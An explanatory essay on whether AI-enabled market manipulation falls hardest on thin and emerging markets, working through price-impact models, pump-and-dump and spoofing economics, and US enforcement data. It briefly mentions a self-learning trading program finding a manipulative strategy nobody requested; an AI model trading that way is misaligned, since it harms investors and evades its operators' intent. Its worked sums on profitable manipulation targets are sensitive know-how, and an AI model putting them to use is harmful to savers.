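# Why AI-enabled market manipulation may hit thin and emerging markets hardest

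## Market manipulation, thin markets and what AI changes

Market manipulation is the deliberate distortion of the price of something people trade, such as shares, bonds or wheat, usually by someone who stands to profit from it. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, a summary of work by the law professor Tom Lin, begins its history with traders in eighteenth-century Amsterdam who spread false rumours in coffeehouses to push up share prices. In the United States, Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 partly to stop such manipulation. Artificial intelligence now makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce and automated trading easier to run. A common worry is that the harm will fall hardest on markets where few shares change hands, small savers do much of the trading and the regulator is weak.

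*The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) defines manipulation as intentional conduct that drives a price away from its competitive level, or further away if competition was already imperfect. A fund that buys a share because its analysts have found good news also raises the price, but this is not manipulation because the new price reflects the share's value more accurately.

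### A small order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through an order book, according to Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit Order Books*. An order book is the list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. An invented one for a little-traded share might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $10.10 | 300 |
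| | $10.04 | 200 |
| | $10.02 | 100 |
| Offers to buy | $10.00 | 100 |
| | $9.98 | 200 |
| | $9.94 | 300 |

The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer will pay, in this example $10.00. The ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will accept, $10.02. The bid-ask spread is the difference, two cents, and the midpoint, $10.01, is roughly what people mean by "the price". Depth is the number of shares waiting at each price.

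Someone who wants 300 shares at once must buy the 100 offered at $10.02 and the 200 at $10.04, for a total of $3,010. The ask is now $10.10 and the midpoint $10.05, so this small purchase has raised the midpoint by four cents. Economists call this effect price impact. If the buyer sells the shares immediately, the waiting buyers pay only $2,996, so the round trip loses $14.

If every quantity in the table were 100 times larger, the bid, the ask and the spread would stay the same, but an order for 300 shares would no longer move the price. Raising the midpoint by the same four cents would take 30,000 shares, and the round trip would cost $1,400.

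The second book is more liquid than the first: people can trade more of the share quickly without moving its price much. The economist Albert Kyle, whom Gould and colleagues quote, split liquidity into tightness (how little it costs to get in and out), depth (how large an order must be to shift the price by a given amount) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a random shock). The two books are equally tight, but the second is deeper. A snapshot doesn't show resiliency, which matters a good deal to a manipulator. If new sellers refill the gap at $10.02 within seconds, the distortion disappears before anyone can use it.

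### By information, by trades, by orders

Information-based manipulation distorts a price with false or misleading news. Jonathan Lebed, a teenager in New Jersey, did this 11 times through posts on Yahoo Finance message boards and made $800,000 (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006, *Stock Market Manipulations*). In the usual pattern, called a pump-and-dump, a manipulator buys a security, promotes it misleadingly, then sells to the people who believed the promotion.

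Trade-based manipulation works through actual buying and selling. Aggarwal and Wu give the example of Citigroup, which in August 2004 placed orders to sell €11 billion of eurozone government bonds within two minutes. The trading platform's rules kept dealers from adjusting their prices quickly. Citigroup then bought back €4 billion of the bonds and made a profit of €15 million.

Order-based manipulation doesn't require a trade. In the small book above, an order to buy 5,000 shares at $10.01 would raise the midpoint by half a cent and make demand look much larger than it is, and the trader could cancel it before anyone sold to them. This is spoofing, which US law defines by the intent to cancel the order before execution. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission or CFTC (2013), refused commenters' requests to also require proof of an intent to manipulate.

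Real schemes mix these methods, and the list is not complete. Pirrong reports an older classification by the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale that has no class for manipulation through orders but has one for actions that change what the asset is worth. AI adds little to schemes that rely on such actions, like the one in which the managers of the American Steel and Wire Company bet against the company's shares, announced that they were closing the mills, took their profit when the price fell and then reopened the mills.

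Article 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually known as the Market Abuse Regulation, covers all three methods (transactions, orders and the spreading of false information) and expressly includes orders from algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies. It is less clear whether the article covers a newer possibility, in which a manipulator plants false material on forums that trading models read, distorting the models' output without necessarily deceiving any human investor. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, suggests that the article's catch-all phrase "any other behaviour" may need reinterpretation to cover this.

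### Thin and emerging are different properties

*Thin Markets* (Rostek and Weretka, 2008) defines a thin market as one with few buying or selling offers. Each trader's order is then large relative to the market, so trading moves the price. A whole market or a single security can be thin, in any country, and thinness is a matter of degree. Even on the New York Stock Exchange, a typical large institution's order would make up more than 60 per cent of trading volume if the institution placed it all at once, so institutions spread their orders over days.

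"Emerging" describes an economy. An emerging market is the financial market of a middle-income country, as index providers or the International Monetary Fund class it, and the smaller and less accessible ones go by the name of frontier markets. The two properties cross:

| | Rich country | Emerging or frontier country |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy trading | A large US stock | India's index options |
| Thin trading | A US penny stock | A frontier-market share |

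A penny stock is a very low-priced share, often in a tiny company, that dealers trade away from the main exchanges. An index option is a contract whose payoff depends on the level of a share index. Private investors and trading firms in India trade these options in huge numbers.

Markets that are thin but not emerging, or emerging but not thin, help separate the effects of thin trading from those of weak supervision. US penny stocks are thinly traded but overseen by one of the best-funded regulators in the world, so manipulation there is evidence about thinness but little evidence about weak supervision. India's index options are the reverse case, heavily traded in an emerging market. Aggarwal and Wu separately name the US over-the-counter market, where penny stocks trade, and emerging financial markets as places where manipulation remained a serious issue. Much public discussion treats thin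 and emerging markets as the same, and so uses findings about one kind of market to support conclusions about another.

### The manipulator's accounts

Whether a scheme is worth attempting comes down to a short sum:

Expected profit = G − C − D − pF

G is the gain, C the cost of moving the price, D the cost of deceiving people, p the probability that the authorities detect and punish the scheme, and F the penalty if they do.

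A manipulator can gain by selling at the distorted price, but this is hard to do. In the small book, the buyer of 300 shares pushed the midpoint up to $10.05, but the best waiting buyer still offered $10.00. On average, someone who just buys and then sells will buy high and sell low, which Aggarwal and Wu call the unravelling problem. To profit, the manipulator has to persuade other people to raise their bids. Allen and Gale proved in *Stock Price Manipulation* that a trader who knows nothing can do this without making a false statement, and can profit from buying and selling alone, provided other investors think the trader might know something.

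The gain can also come from a linked contract. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) describes traders who deliberately lose money on trades that push a published price index because they hold a larger position that pays out on the index. Suppose the buyer in the small book also holds a contract that pays the change in the midpoint on 1,000 shares. The four-cent rise earns $40 on the contract, while the trades lose $14. The buyer would break even with a contract covering 350 shares, compared with 35,000 in the deeper book. This arithmetic ignores how others would react, but it shows why the size of the linked position matters as much as the thinness of the market.

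Liquidity determines C and also limits G, because a thin market has few people to sell to. Investors' sophistication determines D and much of G, since credulous buyers are easier to persuade and pay more. The regulator's capacity determines p and, through the courts, F.

Statutory penalties can look severe even when the probability of punishment, p, is small. *Market Manipulation*, from Austria's Financial Market Authority (FMA), gives the maximum administrative fine as €5 million or three times the gain, with forfeiture of the gain on top; cases that go to court can bring six months to five years in prison. If the triple fine applies to a large scheme, and prison and other costs are ignored, a manipulator who is punished loses four times the gain. The scheme is therefore profitable on average whenever the chance of punishment is below one in four. For a gain of €100,000 and the full €5 million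 fine, the threshold drops to about 2 per cent. Whether the penalties make manipulation unprofitable depends on whether the real probability is above such thresholds, and nobody can observe it directly because undetected schemes leave no record.

AI's clearest effect is to lower the cost of deception. Text, pictures and voices that once took a team weeks to produce now take one person an afternoon. This cost is largely fixed, so lowering it also changes which securities are worth targeting. Suppose a scheme in a tiny stock could earn at most $5,000 after trading costs and expected penalties. If the fake research notes and fake enthusiasts cost $8,000 to produce, the scheme loses money. If they cost $200, it is profitable. A scheme that could earn $1 million in a large stock is profitable at either cost. Cheaper deception should therefore make more small targets profitable, including thinly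 traded securities.

That argument fails if deception was already nearly free. Lebed needed only a message board. In April 2025, according to the AFM, a false post about US tariffs from an account with about 1,100 followers moved the S&P 500 from a loss of 4.7 per cent on the day to a gain of 3.4 per cent within minutes. A person can write a one-sentence rumour without a language model.

For the other terms AI pulls both ways:

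- Better forecasting lets market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, quote tighter prices and stay in the market in bad times. That raises C, and the AFM thinks the gain in pricing may be greatest in less liquid assets.
- Trading software that randomises its timing or scatters its orders over several venues is harder to catch. Lin adds that regulators often work with old technology and small budgets and lose experienced staff to the firms they police. On the other side, the same pattern-finding methods help supervisors and exchanges to search trading records.
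- F becomes less certain when a self-learning program finds a manipulative strategy that nobody asked for. Lin argues that securities law looks for people with discernible bad intentions. The AFM's position is that a firm answers for whatever its models do. In April 2026 it also found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread, so this remains mostly a question about the near future.

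### The claim in three parts

The statement that AI-enabled manipulation hits thin and emerging markets hardest bundles together three claims that evidence could test one at a time:

1. Thin securities offer manipulators a better return than heavily traded ones, because C shrinks faster than G as trading dries up.
2. AI makes deception cheaper or more lucrative, and does so most where retail investors, private people trading for their own account, do much of the trading.
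3. Regulators in emerging markets detect and punish less manipulation than those in rich countries, and AI widens the gap.

Any of these claims could be false while the others hold. Prices in thin markets might be easy to move, but moving them might be unprofitable because there is no one to sell to. Retail investors might already have been so easy to fool that AI makes no difference, or they might use AI to check what they read. A small regulator might gain more from buying surveillance software than a large one that has had its own for years.

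All three conditions could also hold in different places, with thin trading in the US over-the-counter market, heavy retail trading in India and weak enforcement somewhere else. The title claim needs them to occur in the same place. It also depends on how "hardest" is defined, because a loss that is trivial in dollars can be large relative to a small market or to the savings of the people in it.

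Official assessments do not settle whether AI-enabled manipulation will hit thin and emerging markets hardest. The IMF noted in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that generative AI could bring algorithmic trading to less technologically sophisticated venues. It also noted that more volatile capital flows could destabilise smaller and less liquid markets, though that is a different danger from manipulation. The market participants whom IMF staff consulted mostly expected AI to benefit emerging economies, partly by deepening their local financial markets, which would make prices there more expensive to move.

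### Manipulation and investment fraud

In an investment fraud, the victim pays for something that does not exist or never arrives, such as an account on a fake trading app or a stake in a fictitious fund. The fraudster may use a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, to make a well-known investor appear to recommend the scheme. Nobody trades a real security, so no market price moves.

A promoter can use the same video to send viewers to a real, little-traded share that the promoter already owns. This is a pump-and-dump, which is both fraud and manipulation. A fraud is also manipulation if the victims' money goes through a market and moves a price. The legal definition of manipulation is a little wider than this economic one, because the European Union's rule also covers conduct that is only likely to give a false signal.

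The distinction matters because much of the evidence about deepfakes and money concerns fraud. The Regulatory Review repeats an estimate that deepfake misconduct rose by 1,000 per cent between 2022 and 2023, but that figure counts incidents and is not tied to any change in a share price. The 2023 fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon is a different kind of evidence because it coincided with a fall in the market. Cheaper deception is enough for a fraudster, who has no C to pay in the manipulator's sum and does not need a thin market. A wave of deepfake scams in an emerging economy is therefore good evidence that its savers are easy to deceive, which bears on D, but not that its share prices are easy to move.

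## Why a thinly traded price is cheap to move but hard to profit from

The cost of moving a price, C in the manipulator's calculation, can be several thousand times higher for a large company's shares than for a small company's. Economists have three common ways to estimate it.

The oldest comes from a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the set-up: a trader who knows what the asset is worth hides orders among those of noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price from the total. In Kyle's solution the price moves in a straight line with that total:

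Price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold)

λ, the price change per share ordered, is called Kyle's lambda. In the one-period version of the model, it equals half the standard deviation of the asset's value divided by the standard deviation of net noise trading. If these standard deviations are $2 and 10,000 shares, λ is $0.0001 and an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by ten cents. With a tenth of the noise trading, the same order moves the price by a dollar, because the market maker has more reason to suspect that the buyer knows something.

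Estimating λ takes data on whether the buyer or the seller started each trade, which many markets don't publish. Yakov Amihud's illiquidity ratio, from 2002, needs only daily prices and turnover. It is the size of the day's price change divided by the value traded, averaged over many days. For example, suppose stock A trades $200,000 a day and typically moves 3 per cent in a day, while stock B trades $200 million and moves 1.5 per cent. The ratio is about 15 per cent per million dollars for A and 0.0075 per cent for B, so A's is 2,000 times as high. The ratio is crude because it attributes every price change to trading, including those that news would have caused anyway.

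### The square-root law

Researchers call a large order that an investor has split into many small ones a metaorder. When they measured the impact of metaorders, they found that it does not grow in a straight line. Four times the order moves the price only about twice as far:

Impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price move, and Y is a number close to one. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) reports roughly this shape for shares, futures and currencies, from the mid-1990s onwards and across very different trading strategies. The most thorough test, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), used eight years of records for every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. An exact square root has an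 exponent of 0.5. Across 2,299 stock samples, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after correction for a small statistical bias.

Rearranging the formula gives the amount of buying needed for a chosen price move. The table assumes Y = 1 and a target price move of 1 per cent. The spreads are also assumptions, though a gap this large between the spreads of a tiny stock and a large one is normal.

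| | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily trading | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Daily volatility | 3% | 1.5% |
| Buying needed for a 1% rise | about $22,000 | about $89 million |
| Share of a day's trading | 11% | 44% |
| Slippage | $148 | $593,000 |
| Bid-ask spread (assumed) | 2% | 0.02% |
| Half the spread, paid on the purchase | $222 | $8,900 |

Moving stock B's price by the same amount takes 4,000 times as much buying. A factor of 1,000 comes from its larger volume and a factor of four from its lower volatility, which is squared in the formula for order size. Slippage is the extra the buyer pays because the price rises during the purchase. Under a square-root curve, the average price paid is two-thirds of the way from the starting price to the final price, so the buyer of stock A overpays by 0.67 per cent on $22,000. The spread makes up 60 per cent of the cost of buying stock A,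 compared with 1.5 per cent for stock B.

These figures lie outside the range where the formula works well. In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) studied 7.7 million orders by US institutions and found that the formula holds reasonably well for orders between 0.1 and 10 per cent of a day's volume. Above that, impact seems to level off or even fall, probably because investors who trade that much buy more when the price happens to dip. A 0.3 per cent move stays within the range for both stocks and takes $2,000 of buying in A and $8 million in B, which is still a ratio of 4,000.

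Researchers have also mostly left out the thinly traded stocks that matter most here. Bucci and colleagues discarded orders in highly illiquid shares, and Sato and Kanazawa kept only stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders. *Beyond the square root* (2014) included small US companies in its sample of several million orders, and found evidence for a logarithmic curve rather than a square-root one. Nobody in this literature has shown that either curve holds for a share with a few dozen trades a day.

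Y = 1 is also a rough choice. The Tokyo average was 0.842. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found values close to 0.5 for European futures and a few Paris shares, and Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found 0.69 for Apple, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Halving Y quadruples the buying needed, to $89,000 in stock A and $356 million in stock B. The ratio between these amounts holds only if Y is the same in thin and heavily traded stocks, and Sato and Kanazawa list as an open question what makes Y larger or smaller.

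For large moves, the formula gives implausible answers. It implies that doubling the price of stock A would take $222 million of buying, more than four years of its normal turnover. Promoted penny stocks sometimes double within days, so most of the rise must come from other people's purchases rather than the promoter's.

### Selling pushes the price back

Suppose the manipulator of stock A has raised the price by 1 per cent and now sells. Suppose also that the price holds its full rise until the selling starts, and that sales push it down as purchases pushed it up. The manipulator bought at an average of 0.67 per cent above the starting price and sells at an average of 0.33 per cent above it, losing $74, plus $444 for crossing the spread twice.

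Waiting to sell increases the loss, because the price impact fades after the buying stops. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) puts the impact at about two-thirds of its peak by the end of the day and about one-third after some 50 days. If the selling starts from the two-thirds level, the loss in the thin stock is $592, including the spread. The same round trip in stock B loses about $610,000, but that is a smaller share of the money at risk, at 0.7 per cent against 2.7 per cent for the thin stock.

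In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), Huberman and Stanzl defined a "price manipulation" as a round trip, or series of trades that ends with no position, that has a positive expected profit. The definition does not involve deceit. They proved that if trades move the price permanently, and by a rule that stays the same over time, such profits can be ruled out only if the price change is proportional to the size of the trade.

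Suppose a trade permanently moves the price by the square root of its size, so that one share moves it by $1 and nine shares move it by $3. The price starts at $100. A trader buys nine shares one at a time, at $101, $102 and so on up to $109, and pays $945. Selling all nine at once pushes the price down only to $106 and brings in $954, a profit of $9. That profit would grow without limit as the number of shares rose, and no market could stay open on such terms. If impact were instead proportional to trade size, at $1 a share, the sale would push the price back to $100 and the trader would lose $45.

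Huberman and Stanzl suspected that empirical work showing curved impact had mistaken temporary effects for permanent ones, rather than concluding that traders were missing profits. Temporary impact can be curved without making round trips profitable. Kyle's model doesn't allow profitable round trips either, contrary to a conjecture by the economist Fischer Black.

The remaining case is price impact that fades over time, as it does in the data. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, showed that if impact fades exponentially, only linear impact rules out profitable round trips, but his conditions seemed to allow square-root impact if the fading was slower. Lee (2026), in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, proved that when impact depends on the square root of trading speed and then fades, a profitable round trip exists at every rate of fading.

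Lee also proved that the profitable round trip disappears if the square root applies to the accumulated impact instead of the trading speed. It also disappears if the model includes two ordinary costs together, a bid-ask spread and a charge that grows with the square of trading speed; neither is enough alone. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) derives curved impact differently, from a price that responds linearly to net buying and other traders who trade against the price move. That model has no profitable round trip either. The square-root law is therefore compatible with a market in which nobody can profit from round trips alone.

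Even where a profitable round trip of trades exists, a trader still has to find it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests this search in a simulated market that contains one. Errors in estimating the market's parameters from a limited sample reduced the profit, and none of the methods tested found the round trip when prices were very volatile. Thin stocks tend to be volatile and produce little data, so such round trips are hard to find in them.

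### Someone to sell to

The condition for escaping the trap is easy to write down. Let λ₁ be the impact of each dollar while the manipulator buys, λ₂ the impact while the manipulator sells, and Q the size of the position in dollars. With straight-line, lasting impact and no spread:

Profit = ½ × (λ₁ − λ₂) × Q²

(with both λs in proportional terms). The manipulator gains only if the price responds less to the sales than it did to the purchases.

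A trader can profit from moving a price without any trickery if buying moves it more than selling does. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, note that buyers can usually choose when to trade and tend to cluster, while people who need cash must sell when they need it. Outside the clusters, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from someone with information, so it moves the price further. Predictable changes in liquidity can also make manipulation profitable, if someone buys in a quiet period and sells in a busy one. Huberman and Stanzl derived limits on how far liquidity can vary before such trades become profitable.

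In the model of Allen and Gale (1992), an uninformed trader can profit because other investors believe a large buyer may know something, such as a coming takeover. The price stays up while they wait for an announcement, and the trader sells before they realise that none is coming. According to Huberman and Stanzl, the result also requires a limit on how much each trader can trade, so it does not contradict their theorem.

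Aggarwal and Wu added information seekers to this account, investors who watch prices, volume and rumours for signs of what insiders know. In their model, having more information seekers raises the manipulator's profit because they compete with one another for the shares. A share that nobody follows has no such investors to mislead. In the US cases that Aggarwal and Wu collected, the manipulators were typically people who could plausibly know something, such as company insiders and brokers, and prices at the time they sold were higher in the more liquid stocks. The sample contains only schemes that the SEC caught, but they doubt that this produced the pattern, since trades should be easier to hide in a liquid stock.

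Promotion is the blunter method. It brings in buyers just when the manipulator wants to sell, which lowers λ₂ directly.

A manipulator who holds a contract linked to the stock's price can profit without finding buyers for the shares at the higher price. To cover the $592 lost on the round trip in stock A, the contract must pay out, at the peak, on a 1 per cent rise in about $59,000 worth of the stock. For stock B, it must cover about $61 million worth. Exchanges seldom list options on a stock that trades $200,000 a day, and a dealer asked to write a private one might be suspicious. A more attractive target is a large contract tied to a price that is set in thin trading, such as a benchmark or a closing price. India's regulator alleged in 2025 that the US trading firm Jane Street had moved an index in the cash market to profit on much larger options positions.

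### The case for a middling target

Followers' money makes it possible to compare targets of different sizes. Suppose a promoter can persuade people to put $1 million into any stock. Before the campaign, the promoter quietly builds up a position worth one day's trading, but never more than $1 million, because there would be nobody to sell the rest to. The followers buy, and the promoter then sells the whole position. Bucci and colleagues found that the market responds to net buying, so each sale takes back part of the rise. With the square-root law, Y = 1 and 3 per cent volatility throughout, the gains before spreads and penalties are:

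| Stock's daily trading | Promoter's position | Rise before the promoter sells | Promoter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 30% | $3,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 6.7% | $12,700 |
| $1 million | $1 million | 3% | $20,000 |
| $20 million | $1 million | 0.67% | $4,500 |
| $200 million | $1 million | 0.21% | $1,400 |

The dollar amounts are unreliable because the followers' purchases in the smaller stocks are many times larger than any order the formula describes. The finding that profit peaks between the smallest and largest stocks is more reliable. In the smallest stock, the price jumps but the promoter holds too little to gain much, and in the largest, the promoter's full position earns almost nothing because the price barely moves.

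A promoter's profit peaks in stocks where a day's trading roughly matches the money that followers bring. If AI helped promoters reach ten times as many people, the best target would therefore be a stock about ten times larger, further from the thinnest end of the market.

### Spoofing favours the middle too

A spoofer can profit from moving a price without having to unload a position at an inflated price. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows how this can work even when everyone knows that spoofing goes on. In the model, an asset is worth either +1 or −1, with equal odds, and a fraction α of traders know which. Some traders cancel orders for innocent reasons, so the market maker cannot tell whether a cancelled order was sincere. A spoofer who wants to buy places a sell order, cancels it and then buys. A sell order known to be sincere would lower the market maker's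 estimate of the asset's value by α, and even a doubtful one lowers it a little, so the spoofer buys at a lower price. Spoofing spreads until the gain falls to the expected penalty.

If α is close to zero, orders carry hardly any information, so the market maker ignores them whether or not they are cancelled. If α is high, orders are very informative, but a trader who switches from selling to buying looks suspicious because honest informed traders stay on one side. Spoofing is most common at intermediate values of α. Since a higher α also means wider spreads and larger price impact, Williams and Skrzypacz infer that spoofing should be most prevalent in markets of intermediate liquidity.

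Spoofing is more attractive when innocent cancellations make it harder to detect. High-frequency traders cancel orders constantly, so spoofing is easier to hide in markets full of them than on a small exchange where people place most orders. If AI brings automated trading to small exchanges, it may make spoofing harder to detect there too.

Thin trading can also both help and hinder a spoofer. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, found that spoofing is profitable when the spoofer wants many shares relative to the order book and the false order is unlikely to be filled. Their model showed no clear effect of depth itself. They cite evidence from Korea that spoofers preferred small, volatile stocks, while Williams and Skrzypacz cite a study of Taiwanese futures in which spoofing was more likely when volume was high. Martínez-Miranda,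 McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, treat poor liquidity as the obstacle that a trader spoofs to overcome, but the trader then needs good liquidity to get the real orders filled.

In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, traders can also place the false order in one asset and trade another whose value is correlated with it. This works less well than spoofing a single asset, so a well-funded regulator can eliminate it cheaply. A regulator short of resources cannot, and does best by splitting its monitoring in fixed proportions between single markets and the links between them.

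### The smallest worthwhile target

If cheaper deception makes smaller stocks worth attacking, the square-root law can help estimate how much smaller. Suppose that AI cuts the fixed cost of an attempt from an illustrative $50,000 to $500. Suppose also that a campaign brings in followers' money equal to a quarter of a day's trading, and the promoter sells into all of it. With 3 per cent volatility, the square-root law then gives a gain of 0.25 per cent of the stock's daily trading value.

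If the scheme has a fixed cost of $50,000, it breaks even only in a stock that trades at least $20 million a day. If the cost falls to $500, the threshold falls in proportion, to $200,000 a day, which is stock A's daily volume. Most exchanges list many more small companies than large ones, so the number of targets could rise sharply. The budget for one $50,000 attempt would also pay for a hundred $500 attempts, which a single operator might run at the same time.

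But AI does not reduce the spread. Buying and then selling $50,000 of stock A across a 2 per cent spread would cost the promoter $1,000, twice the gain. To make $500 after that cost, the scheme would have to bring in about $240,000 of followers' money, more than a day's trading. The promoter can avoid some of the cost by posting a bid and waiting for sellers, but in a stock with a few trades a day that could take weeks.

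The expected penalty also behaves like a fixed cost if fines and prison terms do not shrink with the size of the scheme. If it is $20,000 per attempt, the total falls from $70,000 to $20,500 and the threshold from $28 million a day to $8.2 million, a drop of about 70 per cent instead of 99 per cent. Running many schemes also raises the odds of getting caught at least once. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of detection, the chance that at least one in a hundred is detected is 87 per cent. The argument from cheap deception therefore applies mainly where regulators are weak and small schemes carry little risk of punishment.

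A large position in a thinly traded stock takes a long time to sell. A promoter who holds one day's trading volume of stock A and sells at a tenth of daily volume needs ten trading days to sell it all, while the price impact of the buying fades and followers lose interest. Selling faster pushes the price down, which brings back the loss on the round trip.

A small free float, meaning few shares available to trade, makes a company's share price easier to push up and a position harder to sell. Aggarwal and Wu describe the manipulation of China Venture Capital, whose share price rose from about 10 renminbi in December 1998 to 84 in February 2000, then fell to 15 by January 2001. The manipulators at one time controlled more than half of the shares. They used about 5.4 billion renminbi, and the principal among them made between 110 and 169 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of that sum. A language model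 could have written the false statements they gave to the press, but they would still have needed the capital.

Running a hundred schemes also takes brokerage accounts. Brokers in most countries must check who their clients are, and foreign investors must register before trading in many emerging markets. AI probably makes forged documents cheaper too, but the operator still needs a real account, and money passing through it leaves a trail. These constraints limit a foreign operator working across dozens of small markets more than a local broker who already has the accounts.

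Restrictions on short selling, the sale of borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, mostly block schemes that push prices down. They may explain why the vast majority of the US cases that Aggarwal and Wu collected involved attempts to raise a price. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, describe how a falling share price can damage the company itself, for instance by leading it to abandon a good investment, so that the lower price turns out to be justified even though the seller had no information. A ban on short selling prevents this, but it also keeps out people who would bet against an inflated price, which helps anyone running a pump-and-dump. In the thinnest stocks a ban changes little, because there are seldom any shares to borrow.

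## Where prosecuted manipulation has happened

If the arithmetic of price impact is right, manipulators should prefer stocks that are small but not tiny. Enforcement records are the obvious place to check this, but they include only schemes that someone noticed and a regulator thought it could prove.

### The American cases of the 1990s

Aggarwal and Wu searched the SEC's litigation releases from January 1990 to October 2001 for the word "manipulation" together with the statute sections that forbid it. They found 142 cases and could identify the market in 100 of them. Of those, 68 took place over the counter, on the OTC Bulletin Board and the Pink Sheets, two quotation systems for shares without an exchange listing. Another 24 took place on the main markets: 17 on the Nasdaq National Market, four on the American Stock Exchange and three on the New York Stock Exchange. Six took place on smaller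 regional exchanges and two on Nasdaq's Small Cap Market. More than half of the manipulated stocks were penny stocks with very little trading.

The over-the-counter venues were both thin and lightly regulated. Before June 2000, companies on the Bulletin Board did not have to file annual reports, and the Pink Sheets required almost no disclosure. The number of cases alone therefore can't separate the effect of thin trading from that of weak rules. The Small Cap Market offers a partial test, because its companies were small and fairly illiquid but had to follow rules close to those of the main Nasdaq market. Aggarwal and Wu interpret its two cases in twelve years as a sign that oversight protects even small markets. That is plausible, but the Bulletin Board included much smaller companies, some 2,000 of which had an average market value of $1 million or less.

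Brokers took part in 64 per cent of the 142 cases, company insiders in 48 per cent and shareholders with at least 5 per cent of the company in 32 per cent. Most schemes involved several people. They spread rumours in 56 per cent of cases, and in 40 per cent they traded between accounts they controlled, to make a stock look actively traded. About 39 per cent of cases from January 2000 onwards involved rumours on the internet.

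The WAMEX Holdings case combined these methods. WAMEX was a Bulletin Board company that said it would run an electronic trading system for stocks. According to the SEC, its executives and a stock promoter announced about $6.9 million of funding, only a fraction of which had arrived, while the promoter traded through accounts in other people's names at a Canadian broker to push up the price. The shares rose from $1.375 to a high of $22 between December 1999 and June 2000, and the group sold 6.9 million of them for a profit of more than $24 million.

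Aggarwal and Wu found trading data for 78 of the manipulated stocks, complete for 51. The median scheme lasted 202 days.

| | Year before | During the scheme | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily return | 1.7% | 2.7% | −0.3% |
| Shares traded per day, as a share of all the company's shares | 0.8% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Daily volatility | 24% | 57% | 12% |

A few extreme stocks dominate these averages, as expected among shares that can go from one cent to two in a day. Prices fell by an average of 27 per cent after the schemes ended but stayed well above where they had started. Aggarwal and Wu's model predicts a full reversal, and they suspect that one year was too short to see it.

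The study also compared each manipulated stock with ten others of similar size and market risk. Before the schemes began, the manipulated stocks did not trade significantly less than these peers, but their prices were more volatile. So the manipulators who were caught had targeted small, volatile stocks, but not ones that were unusually thinly traded for their size.

### Correcting for the cases nobody found

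Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) argue in *Stock Price Manipulation: Prevalence and Determinants* that if the SEC catches schemes more readily when they move the price a lot, Aggarwal and Wu's findings about prices and the choice of stock could be badly biased. Their example compares manipulators of high and low intelligence, but the same numbers work for stocks. Suppose there are 50 thin stocks and 50 heavily traded ones, and manipulators attack ten of each. The regulator catches nine of the schemes in thin stocks and only one in the heavily traded stocks. Based on the schemes caught, thin stocks would appear nine times as likely to be targets, although the risk is the same, and 10 per cent of stocks would appear to have been attacked, although the true share is 20 per cent.

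The solution is to find a trait that is associated with manipulation but does not affect detection. Suppose the 20 targets, and no other stocks, belong to a fund whose manager is about to report results. Ten of the thin stocks have this trait and the regulator has caught nine schemes among them, so a stock with the trait has roughly a 90 per cent chance of being a target. Ten heavily traded stocks also have the trait, which implies about nine schemes among them instead of the one the regulator caught. The estimated rate of manipulation across all 100 stocks rises to 18 per cent, close to the true rate of 20 per cent.

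Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate manipulation and detection together, using three linked equations. These give the chance that someone manipulates a stock on a given day, the chance that automated surveillance flags it, and the chance that the regulator finds it some other way, such as through a complaint. To separate the chance of manipulation from the chance of detection, they use facts that appear only after the event. For example, a price jump in the last minutes of trading that reverses the next morning can draw a regulator's attention, but it can't have influenced the decision to manipulate.

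They applied the method to closing prices, the last prices of the day, which people manipulate because fund managers' reported results and the payoffs of many contracts depend on them. Their data covered 184 prosecuted instances between 1998 and 2005, in 31 stocks on two US and two Canadian exchanges, and about 1.25 million other daily closing prices. They estimate that manipulators distort about 1.1 per cent of closing prices, and that for every prosecuted instance, another 308 to 326 go undetected or unprosecuted.

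Comerton-Forde and Putniņš ranked stocks into fifths from most to least liquid and found that the third and fourth fifths were most at risk, and the thinnest fifth less so. They argue that few people have a reason to move the closing price of a very thin stock, because funds hold little of it, it seldom has options or a place in a major index, and brokers rarely handle large orders in it. This fits the argument that manipulators do best with stocks of middling liquidity, but the reason is different. That argument is about promoters, who run out of shares to sell when a stock is tiny, whereas here a fund manager who props up a tiny holding barely changes the fund's results.

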